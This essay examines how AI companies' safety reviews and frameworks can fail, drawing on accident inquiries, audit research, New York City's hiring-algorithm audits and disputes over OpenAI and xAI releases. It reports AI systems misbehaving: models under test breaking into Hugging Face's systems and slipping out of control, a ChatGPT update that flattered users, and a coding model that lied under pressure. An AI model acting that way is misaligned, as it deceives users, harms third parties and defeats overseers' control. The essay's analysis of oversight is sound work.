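After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and where trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safeguards can make such a system harder to understand. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A second committee reviewing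 an AI model could do similar harm if each committee assumed that the other had read the full test results. An analyst who accepts Perrow's view would never estimate the risk as zero, however many reviews the company added, and would put more effort into limiting the damage, for example by releasing a model to a few users first.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organizations and attributed their safety to habits such as paying close attention to small problems, having backup for important tasks, and letting junior staff act. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. On this view, the second committee will help if its members have these habits, so an analyst should measure how often staff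 raise problems and what happens after they do.

Both theories have serious weaknesses. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet none has detonated by accident in more than 60 years. He put manufacturing among the least accident-prone, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded that he might have judged some systems complex because they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

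*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that aircraft carrier crews have an easier task than NASA had. The crews understand their technology almost completely, and in peacetime they can stop flying in bad weather. A junior sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. An AI company sells a product that its own engineers only partly understand, and it loses money when it waits. It might still give junior staff the authority to stop an operation but not to start one, but it cannot assume that a carrier's other habits would produce the same results.

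Diane Vaughan's account of *Challenger* describes the normalization of deviance, in which each flight that came home with damaged seals made the damage seem more normal. The commission wrote that managers had come to accept it "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1986). If Vaughan is right, reviewers can become more likely to miss a danger with every success. A second committee from the same company would probably share its colleagues' idea of what is normal. An analyst would therefore count the company's exceptions and compare each release with the original standard, because comparing it with the previous release would hide a slow decline.

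Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. A person in charge of a dangerous activity gives instructions, gets information back, and keeps a mental picture of what is going on. Accidents happen when an instruction is wrong or missing, or when the picture no longer matches reality. Dulac and colleagues describe how contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed its water-testing laboratory. The private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report bacteria to the government ministries, so officials could not do their job. On this view, a second committee would help if it received information the first lacked and had the power to act on it.

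*Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) restates the theory for health care and other complex systems. Leveson rejects the idea that an accident has a root cause, and wants investigators to ask why the whole arrangement of controls did not prevent the loss. She also distinguishes reliability from safety. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded mall, but it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, a review committee could meet on schedule before every release, follow its procedure exactly, and approve a dangerous model. Like Vaughan, Leveson warns that success leads people to think the risk has fallen when they have only been lucky, and that they then take less care.

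Leveson's theory makes it harder to estimate the probability of governance failure. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that standard methods for calculating risk rest on incomplete assumptions about what causes accidents. The example of the three signatures assumed a fixed chance, one launch in twenty, that an executive would pressure every signer at once. In the model of *Columbia* by Dulac and colleagues, this pressure grows over time. Successful launches raise expectations, which increase the pressure and lead to cuts in safety work. When no accident follows at first, managers conclude that the cuts were harmless and make more. A fixed chance would therefore understate the risk in later years.

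Leveson's approach is the best starting point for a framework because it breaks "oversight failed" down into specific decisions and missing reports that somebody can check. However, she is promoting her own method, and a model that fits *Columbia* in hindsight might not have predicted the accident. A company that maps its controls only once would also miss a slow decline, so it should keep a count of exceptions, as Vaughan's work suggests. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also combined theories, using high-reliability research to describe the culture NASA should have and Perrow's work to warn that more layers of protection are not always better.

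### Applying the lessons to AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from accident research now operate in AI companies. Competition pushes companies to release models. They treat earlier releases that went well as evidence that the next one is safe. Safety researchers and executives work in separate groups, so bad news may not reach the people who decide. The companies also write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, much as Boeing's staff certified Boeing's aircraft. The knowledge needed to check a model comes mainly from building one, so outside assessors tend to fall further behind each year.

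Anyone can confirm from published frameworks that AI companies largely test themselves. It is much less certain that people who urge caution at these companies now have to prove danger, as Thiokol's engineers did. Barkett and colleagues support this claim mostly with theoretical work on technological races, and they have no record of a release meeting comparable to the testimony about *Challenger*. They acknowledge that safety researchers resigning and companies revising their policies fit their theory, but would also fit a company that was learning and adapting.

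They propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or letting its standards slip. Learning should lead to policy changes that follow new information about safety, while slipping standards should lead to changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive. Researchers could test this on companies' published policies, although a company under pressure could also learn something true in the same month that a rival released a model.

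Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that they think the technology industry has failed to learn from past disasters, among them the dangers of constant rush, a culture of "no bad news", and the belief that safe parts add up to a safe system. Their most useful example for AI governance is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a test that revealed the danger of a rise in interest rates, and then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by rewriting an evaluation after a model fails it. Sometimes the evaluation is faulty, so any change should need approval from someone with no stake in the release.

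Kroll and colleagues also doubt that appointing an official critic does much good. In experiments, a devil's advocate has little effect when the group knows the dissent is only a role. A real critic needs independence, information, protection and influence over the decision. They add that the organization should agree beforehand which objections will stop a project, so it does not have to reargue the point under pressure.

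Barkett and colleagues fear that AI companies could drift into a failure too large to recover from, however capable their models become. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of apocalyptic risk from future AI as a distraction, and are concerned with harm from systems already in use, such as software that underestimated how much care Black patients needed. A review committee could fail in the same ways with either kind of risk, so a framework can draw on both works without settling their disagreement.

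The comparison with older industries is weakest where it depends on an agreed standard. NASA's engineers could inspect an O-ring after each flight and measure how far it had eroded beyond what the design allowed. AI developers often have no agreed line between an odd result and a dangerous one, and Barkett and colleagues point out that in a young industry, common practice becomes the standard. Without a written record of a company's original standards, it is hard to say that the company has drifted from them. A published safety framework partly solves this problem because it gives staff and outsiders a dated promise to compare with what the company does later.

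AI companies may also have an advantage over NASA and Boeing, because they employ many people who study catastrophic risk and some of their leaders speak about it often. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does little good while the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. NASA's experience supports them to some extent. When it lost *Columbia* in 2003, the agency knew more than anyone else about how shuttles fail, and it had the commission's report on *Challenger*.

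### What accidents can and cannot prove

Kroll and colleagues write that the risks behind famous disasters were well known beforehand and that people failed to act on them. This is a fair description of Fukushima, but the risk was less clear the night before the *Challenger* launch. When NASA's managers asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he could not. He knew only that cold was "away from goodness." Gas had leaked past the seals on a 75°F launch as well as on a cold one, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage, although Boisjoly argued that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse. Mulloy could point to two bench tests in which an O-ring had worked at 30°F, though neither test used a real joint.

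The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, pointed out that if Boisjoly had claimed to prove that every joint would fail in the cold, he would have been wrong, because the other joints held. The warning about the seals was also one of many. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle flew at any given time with more than 3,000 waivers, for a little over 4,000 critical components. After the accident, investigators knew which ones to read about, but a manager in 1985 did not, and an AI company's safety team with hundreds of odd test results will not know which to investigate either.

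This is a reason to be cautious about blaming people, but it does not excuse the process. A rule requiring the contractor to show that the launch was safe would have stopped *Challenger* without anyone having to predict which joint would leak. The same rule would also have delayed some flights that would have gone well, and a company that adopts it has to accept such delays.

Selection is a more serious problem. Investigators study organizations that had accidents, and rarely study those that faced the same pressure and did not. In a hypothetical group of 200 organizations that run dangerous technology, 160 are under heavy schedule pressure. Four have a disaster, and investigators find heavy pressure in all four. Even if pressure made no difference, the chance of that result would be about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it is not strong evidence that pressure causes disasters. Barkett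 and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, from oil to health care. Such a review confirms that the pattern is common, but not how often it ends in disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept that their own cases have the same limit.

The 737 MAX crashes are hard to explain for the same reason. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for certification work for decades, while flying became very safe. Delegation alone therefore cannot explain the crashes, and a regulator that banned it might lose expertise without gaining much safety. More specific failures, such as managers overruling their engineers, are more plausible causes, but nobody has counted how often that happened on aircraft that turned out to be safe.

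The Columbia board partly filled this gap by comparing NASA with organizations that had better records. The US Navy's nuclear reactor program had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, and it did not let managers responsible for cost and schedule control technical requirements. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit free of schedule and cost pressure, independently checked Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial rockets. Both comparisons favor independent checks, but the board chose organizations already known for success, and the Air Force and commercial rockets may have differed in other ways.

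Warnings written before an accident are better evidence than findings made afterward, because hindsight cannot have shaped them. Reviews of NASA in 1990, 1999 and 2002 found that its safety organization lacked independence, all before foam destroyed *Columbia*. The reviewers could not predict when an accident would happen. All 87 shuttle flights between *Challenger* and *Columbia* returned safely, and for more than twelve years after the 1990 review, anyone at NASA who judged it by results would have concluded that the auditors were wrong.

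## Telling working controls from paperwork

Anyone judging a framework has to find out what each control actually changes. A long run without accidents cannot show that an organization's controls work, and neither can a complete file of signed reviews, because checkbox compliance produces the same paperwork.

### How a control can run in full and do nothing

A safety review before release reduces risk only if the reviewers notice serious problems and the company acts on them. Suppose reviewers notice 80 percent of serious problems, but executives act on only 10 percent of warnings. The review then stops 8 percent of dangerous releases (0.8 × 0.1). Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 10 percent. If executives ignored every warning, the review would stop none, but the company would still have an agenda, minutes and signatures for each release.

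A control can also fail earlier. The reviewers may examine a different version of the model from the one customers get. They may receive the results after the company has announced the launch. Their form may record whether the team ran the tests but not what the tests found.

### Why organizations keep controls that change nothing

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations can end up keeping procedures for show without anyone being dishonest. Organizations need the approval of regulators, customers and the public, and they gain it by having the offices and procedures that people expect of a responsible organization. These procedures often suit the daily work badly, so the organization keeps them for show while people work in their usual way. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. They found an example in American schools, where administrators took great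 care over teachers' certificates but rarely inspected their teaching. At an AI company, a safety committee might have a published charter and monthly meetings while executives settle launch dates in a chat channel that the committee never sees.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, explained in the 1990s why audits often fail to distinguish working controls from paperwork. Auditors cannot inspect all the work of a large organization, so they inspect its system for checking that work. Managers respond by making the system easy to audit, which mostly means producing records. The audit can then become a ritual that reassures everyone without examining the work itself. Kroll and colleagues draw on Power when they warn against performing risk management as an end in itself. They say this describes much of the current auditing and documentation of AI models, which they call "unvalidated risk-reduction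 rituals."

Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law whether or not they changed whom managers hired. Edelman called this symbolic compliance. She and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Courts could similarly come to treat a published AI safety framework as proof of safe conduct.

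An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that companies fit new duties into their existing routines and staff, and in doing so can filter out "the very information about risk and change that regulation seeks to identify." For example, a developer that has to assess harm to vulnerable users might give the job to its benchmarking team, because that team already exists, and get back a benchmark score.

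A rule adopted for show can later change what people do. An equal opportunity office employs people whose job is to take the law seriously, and some of them will press managers to do so. In 2010, the sociologist Tim Hallett described an American primary school where accountability rules had existed mostly on paper until a new principal enforced them. Classroom practice moved closer to the rules, but the change caused considerable turmoil among the teachers. A safety framework that a company adopts for its image likewise gives employees a text to quote when someone wants to skip a step. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The possibility is a reason to keep a weak rule and try to enforce it, but the rule should not be counted as protection in the meantime.

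These theories are easy to apply too freely, because a critic can call a committee decoupled if it changes nothing and symbolic if it changes a little. The theories are most useful when someone can trace a particular control from the document that describes it to the work it is meant to govern, as investigators did after the loss of a British military aircraft.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had escaped, most likely by overflowing during the refuelling, and reached a very hot pipe.

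The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review that Pennington quotes in *Normalisation of Deviance*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on similar documents for AI models.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led that inquiry, and the government published it as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish." Most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document its safety and never really investigated it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership,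 culture and priorities* describes the result as "a documentary rather than analytical exercise."

The safety case did list the danger that destroyed the aircraft, as Hazard H73. Three organizations then had a chance to deal with it:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At meetings in 2004 to hand over the work, it gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
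- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully, but signed off the work. It later went through the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable".
- QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical meeting and signed off without having read any of BAE's reports.

An auditor with a checklist would have found a hazard log, formal handover meetings, an independent adviser and all the necessary signatures. Unlike the signers in the earlier example, the three organizations had no boss in common, but most of their people held the same belief, and that was enough to weaken all three checks together. An AI developer takes a similar risk if its testers, safety committee and outside assessors all assume that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one.

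Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. No one can prove this, but it depends less on hindsight than most such claims. The Nimrod team only had to finish assessing a hazard that had already been identified and numbered, whereas engineers had to interpret unclear data about cold seals the night before *Challenger* flew. A duct carrying hot air had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

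In his talk to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety". He said that the ministry had more safety committees and working parties than the United Nations, and he listed "audits of process only" among the faults of its safety cases. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that their writers would start by looking for danger, and to make them short enough to read. He urged people to keep asking "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?"

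The problem has been hard to fix. Haddon-Cave repeated his criticisms in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), and Britain's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that nuclear operators go back to writing safety cases for their own use, instead of as "a paper exercise for regulatory approval."

Kroll and colleagues still see value in assurance cases, a broader form of the same document, partly because an organization can name the person who must challenge each claim. The Nimrod had such a challenger, QinetiQ, so naming one is not enough. A company also needs evidence that the challenger has read the material, such as a list of the challenger's objections and the answers to them.

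### What auditors ask people to fix

Haddon-Cave examined a single aircraft because it had crashed. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae studied the corrective actions that follow ordinary safety audits, meaning the things an organization must fix afterwards. They concluded, in the title of their paper, that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems." Hutchinson, who discussed the paper on the podcast The Safety of Work, has worked in safety himself and said he took up the subject after becoming disillusioned with how much safety work he had to do. He was therefore not a neutral observer, though that does not make the finding wrong.

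An independent panel reached a similar view of BP after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. The panel was concerned that BP's audits had focused on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place.

Suppose an auditor finds an AI developer testing its models' hacking ability with outdated tools, which makes the models look weaker than they are. The developer could repeat the tests with current tools, or it could add a sentence to its procedure saying that testers should use them. Either action lets the auditor close the finding, but only repeating the tests would give better evidence of how well the models already on sale can hack.

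A board member can apply this distinction by sorting last year's corrective actions into those that changed a test, a safeguard or a decision and those that changed only a document. Some of the document changes will be worthwhile, since a missing record can be a sign that work wasn't done. But if nearly all the actions changed only documents, the audits are probably not addressing the risk.

### New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

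New York City has tried mandatory audits of algorithms on a large scale. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must test each tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7 (0.21 / 0.30). Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

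*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Each employer judges for itself whether it does so. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this situation "null compliance". One would expect it from Edelman's work, because the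 law left the regulated companies to interpret a vague term.

The published results looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have a clear motive for this, since the law's maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost far more. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers hid bad results. Its sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers sent directly to applicants.

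The city's enforcement had the same weakness as the audits. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's work in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, though these were not confirmed violations. The department had a workbook for such reviews but did not use it.

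The state auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But if most callers never got through, it would have received few complaints whether or not employers were obeying the law.

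The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It may become more active anyway. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner who favours aggressive enforcement, though this concerns its work in general. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

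Despite its faults, the law produced records that outsiders could use. The names of the 32 companies came from publications by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, who had tracked down the published audits. Without those reports, the comptroller could not have shown that the department was missing problems. When one employer withdrew an audit that contained two ratios below 0.8, other people had already saved a copy. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had collected all 116 public audits they knew of (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The law also changed the behaviour of at least one employer, which told the Cornell researchers that it did not use its hiring tools for jobs in New York.

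Records are most useful when they contain enough for a second person to repeat the judgment. The comptroller's staff could recheck the hiring audits because the audits contained figures and described methods. A certificate saying that an auditor was satisfied would have given them nothing to recheck. An AI company should therefore keep the test results its reviewers saw and the reasons they gave, as well as their signatures.

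### Tests to run on an AI company

An auditor or board member with access to a company's records can find out fairly quickly whether its reviews affect decisions. They should start by choosing twenty recent reviews at random and tracing each one to the decision it was meant to inform. Whoever made each decision should be able to name something the review found. The auditor or board member has to pick the sample, because the company will offer its best examples.

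He can then count how many of the twenty changed something, for example by delaying a launch, adding a safeguard, limiting who could use a model or making a team repeat a test. The measure suggested earlier, the share of releases that the safety committee finished reviewing before approval, needs this count beside it because it could be 100 percent in a company where no review had ever made a difference.

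The meaning of a count of zero depends on how often reviews normally change something. If they do so one time in five, the chance of finding no changes in twenty reviews is about 1 percent (0.8^20). If they do so one time in ten, the chance is about 12 percent, so the result could easily be bad luck. A count of zero can also occur because engineers who expect a strict review fix problems before it starts. Early drafts and test logs should show whether they did. If those records are inconclusive, the auditor can plant a serious error in an old report and see whether the reviewers find it.

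Comparing the date of the evidence with the date of the decision takes only a few minutes. If an executive approved the release on a Tuesday and the final test results arrived that Thursday, the results cannot have influenced the approval. A public announcement of a launch date should also count as a decision, since it is embarrassing to reverse. Outsiders can sometimes make this comparison from published documents, by checking whether a company released its safety report before or after the model.

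An auditor can learn the most by asking the reviewers and the executive separately what result would stop the release. If both name the same specific result, such as a score on a hacking test, the review probably has a chance of stopping it. If neither can name one, the review resembles New York's law, which sets no minimum impact ratio. This works best before the results arrive, because afterwards people can choose a limit that the model has already met.

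The comptroller's telephone calls suggest one more test for companies that cite a quiet reporting channel as a sign that all is well. A board member can have an employee submit a realistic concern, then see who receives it and how long they take to answer.

A company can pass all these tests and still release a dangerous model, because reviewers who influence every decision can still judge some of them badly. The tests also become less reliable once people know about them. Reviewers who know that an auditor is counting changes can ask for trivial ones, so the auditor has to read the changes as well as count them. A two-week launch delay to fix a safeguard is much stronger evidence that a review works than a reworded paragraph in the final report.

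## What the record of AI companies shows

Most people who want to judge an AI company cannot sample its reviews or question its executives. They have to work from published policies, the safety reports that companies issue with their models, journalism and, since November 2026, a lawsuit by the state of California. These sources vary a great deal in strength, and knowledge of one incident may rest on several of them. It helps to write up each incident under five entries:

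1. What did the framework require?
2. What did the company do?
3. Who decided?
4. How did it come out?
5. What did the company reply?

Each entry then gets its own mark, instead of one mark for the whole incident, because people often agree on what a company did but disagree about whether its rules allowed it. An entry is *established* if anyone can check it in a public document or an official finding. It is *admitted* if the company has acknowledged it against its own interest. It is *reported* if it depends on sources that readers cannot examine, including a company's unsupported statements in its own favour. It is *alleged* if a critic or a plaintiff asserts it and the matter is unsettled.

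### A disputed sentence at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI's safety report for the release, described it as the first launch the company had treated as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model at that level (Fortune, 2026).

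Within days, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of leaving out some of those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI replied that it needs this protection only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this ability. Because SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks, OpenAI may have broken state law if the Midas Project’s reading is correct.

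Nobody disputes that OpenAI released the model without treating the extra safeguards as mandatory. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Midas Project) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI says that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, confirmed its judgment about autonomy, but it has not said who gave the final approval.

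The dispute is therefore about the first entry, what the framework required. OpenAI concedes that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed, and Gallagher reports that two other commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an older online commentary from 2025 by someone with no stake in this release, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. This supports the Midas Project's reading, although the commentary's summary is brief and could have left out a condition about autonomy.

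In OpenAI's defence, it explained its reading in the system card, where critics were bound to find it, and a company trying to hide a breach probably wouldn't have done that. SB 53 also allows for statements about compliance that a developer makes reasonably and in good faith.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. But it concluded from substitute tests that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the extra safeguards.

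The Midas Project's point about timing is harder still to answer. Even if OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence in good faith, it clarified it in the same document that announced the release, when it already knew which reading would let the model go ahead.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project made another accusation, which is easier to check. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 committed the company to assessing each new model in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also committed to assigning the model a tier from one to three in each category, which determines the protective measures it has to take.

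OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards contains a tier. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

OpenAI did rate the models under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity. However, the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment of loss of control, the danger OpenAI had been warning the public about that summer.

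OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI had said much the same when it published that document in May, so it did not invent the argument under pressure. But OpenAI wrote the newer document to satisfy the law, and keeping a promise in one framework does not fulfill a different promise in another.

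OpenAI's failure to publish the tiers would be much more serious if it never assigned them, because it would have skipped the step its staff use to determine which protections a model needs. If it did assign them, it may have managed the risk properly, but withholding them could still breach SB 53, which requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing the tiers with the dates on which it assigned them.

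The evidence is stronger for the missing tiers, which anyone can confirm by opening three system cards, than for the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which depends on how a text is interpreted. But the missing tiers are the easier fault to excuse. The possible penalty is also small. If each of the three releases counted as one violation at the maximum of $1 million, the total would be about 0.0004 percent of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for OpenAI.

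### California's lawsuit

In February, the Attorney General's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. It took public action only after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face days later. At the end of September, the office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded records from OpenAI and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

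Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before asking in August for a stronger law.

On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later passage that gives the same two grounds, consumer protection and nuisance. The state may have chosen these grounds because a court can order a company to end a public nuisance, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state had penalized OpenAI under SB 53 for GPT-5.3-Codex or for the missing tiers.

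The suit is still relevant to governance because the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the July incident, and told the public its testing was under strict control. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, which amounts to incentive pressure. This is only the state's side of the case, which it pleads "on information and belief".

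The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows of this admission only through an opponent's account, so it should count as alleged until OpenAI confirms the figure or the court sees the document. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, did not address the number in the statement that Barmann (2026) quotes in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had cooperated constructively. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages.

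If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers may be able to obtain internal documents and question the people who made the decisions. The inquiries into *Challenger* and the Nimrod relied on this kind of access for their findings, and no outsider has yet had it for a release decision at an AI company.

### Earlier decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve powerful models before release. In 2024, the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests later. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. One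 director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

Microsoft's test has been admitted, but the account of the three changes comes from Hagey's reporting. If that account is right, the directors were relying on the person they supervised to tell them whether a safety check had taken place. Toner found the discrepancy by asking for a document, the method Haddon-Cave recommended after the Nimrod inquiry.

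OpenAI's release of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented bad decision in the record, because the company described it in detail. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, including when they were angry or held mistaken beliefs. It had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no score to support their concern because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway, began to withdraw it within days, and said that launching it had been the wrong call.

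No rule in the published framework clearly forbade this launch. OpenAI included the testers in its review but gave their doubts too little weight against the measurements. Roger Boisjoly was in a similar position before the *Challenger* launch, when he could not quantify his concern about the cold. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a launch even when the measurements look good. It would be useful to check whether it has since delayed a release because of testers' doubts alone.

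### Exemptions at xAI and Google

In August 2025, xAI published a policy with an unusually clear limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they do not believe when pressured to. About a week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. The company justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.

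The Information reported the breach and credited Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, with discovering it. California's governor signed SB 53 the same week, but the law had not yet taken effect, so xAI risked only its reputation. Gallagher argues that lying may be more dangerous in a coding model than in a chatbot, because coding models act on computer systems with less supervision. Even if xAI's reasoning is sound, the policy should state the exemption before the model fails the test.

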